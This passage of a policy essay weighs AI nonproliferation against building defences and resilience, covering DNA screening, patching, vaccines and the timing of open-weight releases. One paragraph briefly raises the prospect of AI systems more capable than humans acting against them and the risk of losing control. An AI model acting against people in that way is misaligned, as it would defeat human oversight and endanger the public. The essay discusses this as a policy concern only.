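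For cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to teach the operators of power grids and other critical systems about the coming attacks and help them change their practices. Governments could pay for new defensive tools built with the best models, so that widely used software includes them before attackers have equally good models. Governments could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

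Her suggestions for biosecurity include:

- screening of orders for DNA and other key materials and services
- vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and factories that can quickly expand production
- stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment
- better systems for detecting outbreaks early.

Toner offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

There are also two ways to lengthen the buffer. Keeping the newest models private for a while delays the date when everyone has the capability. Better forecasts let preparations start sooner, and Toner praises trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a bioweapon.

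Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar position from a wider argument about how society adapts to technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response today, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, that will work on it among other things.

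In their earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which mostly lack the staff to do it themselves. They would also extend bug bounties, which technology companies pay to people who report flaws, to other kinds of organisation. In biology, trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls on materials. Most of these measures would also help against attacks that involve no AI, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out smaller than expected.

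Defences have another advantage when there are many holders. They reduce s in the earlier formula, the chance that an attempt works without interference, and can limit the harm if it does. One software patch or vaccine works against every attacker who relies on the same weakness. The cost of defence depends on how many people and systems need protection, so it stays the same if the number of holders rises from a thousand to a million, while the cost of inspection rises with every new holder.

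### How long defences take

Open-weight models have recently matched leading public models after two to six months. Few past defences were ready in so short a time.

| Defence | A past example |
|---|---|
| Patch for a software flaw | Microsoft issued its patch a month before the EternalBlue leak, but many organisations had not installed it ten weeks after the leak |
| New vaccine | 11 months from publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome to the first authorisation based on large trials |
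| Compulsory DNA screening | The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and senators were still proposing to make screening compulsory in 2026 |
| Worldwide detection network | The CTBTO had installed 94% of its planned monitoring stations after 28 years |

The vaccine arrived exceptionally fast, but more than a million people had already died. The delays in the other cases were mostly organisational or political. Writing a patch takes days or weeks, while getting every hospital to install it can take years. Some of the test-ban stations were missing because the countries that would host them had not yet agreed.

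Governments have already had one clear chance to use an adaptation buffer and largely wasted it. Toner took OpenAI's early 2025 warning about biological threats as a sign that the buffer for that ability had begun. The US government then missed its own deadline for revising the DNA screening rules. Lack of time doesn't explain this well, because the main suppliers were already screening orders and the government only had to require the others to do the same.

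The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that resilience needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of organisations, and that the US government is poor at all of these. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, which is quicker and looks tougher. Kapoor and Narayanan want to improve ordinary policymaking instead, but that could take longer than any adaptation buffer lasts.

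Their wider theory creates a further difficulty, because if institutions take years to absorb a new technology, defenders will be slow to adopt AI. The essay acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change. A hospital, for example, has to find a budget and train its staff before it can use a new model that a criminal can use immediately.

### Where defence may not be enough

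Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. The security of critical infrastructure might prove too hard to overhaul. Several new threats could also arrive together, during an economic or political crisis. If all this happened within a few years, she would be pessimistic about our chances.

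In cybersecurity, defenders have fallen behind before and recovered. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search websites. Better software, automated testing and faster patching eventually made such attacks harder. But that recovery came after many damaging attacks. None of them killed large numbers of people, as an engineered pandemic could, so learning from repeated failures would be a terrible way to prepare for one.

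Hendrycks and colleagues make this central to their case for strict nonproliferation. They argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, where operators may leave old systems unpatched for years. A defence that stops most attacks is then inadequate if one success can kill millions. Their point about biology is strong, but the same argument about a single success applies to their own controls on chips, weights and models, because one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply every attacker.

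Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals and terrorists can use, but none of adapting to machines that are more capable than humans and might act against them. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against such machines. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the resilience approach more broadly, arguing that AI is hard to treat as a normal technology because it may change human life more than any earlier one. If the main danger is loss of control, limits on frontier training address it more directly than stockpiles and patches, and Toner thinks export controls and chip monitoring could be useful for that purpose.

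### What a limited delay can buy

Supporters and critics of nonproliferation disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many supporters, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, keep China from stealing American models and give defenders time to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to want the barriers to last indefinitely. Toner herself favours some delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They regard voluntary pre-release testing as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time if governments do it well.

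The value of a delay depends on whether anyone is building the defence. Suppose a dangerous capability will reach open-weight models in four months, the defence against it will take 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year while people are unprotected.

| Plan | Months unprotected | Risk of catastrophe in that time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 12% |
| Delay open release by six months | 8 | 7% |
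| Finish the defence in nine months | 5 | 4% |
| Do both | 0 | 0% |

In this example, closing the gap takes both measures. If nobody builds the defence, a six-month delay only postpones the same yearly risk. Real defences are never complete, so the risk would not fall to zero, but supporters of control and of resilience would both have reason to prefer the last plan.

Delaying open releases would also avoid most of the drawbacks of strict control. Only the few developers near the frontier would have to hold back their weights, and nobody would need to inspect small offices or monitor home computers. Researchers working on defences could have early access, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

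The hardest question is when the delay should end. Governments could tie release to a particular defence, for example by letting developers publish a model with dangerous biological skills once DNA suppliers reliably catch disguised test orders. A fixed date may arrive before the defences are ready, and waiting until everyone feels safe could make a temporary delay permanent. Tying release to screening would also give developers who want to publish a reason to help improve it. This would work only while every developer with an equally capable model, including those in China, kept to the same condition, since the first one to publish would end the delay for all.
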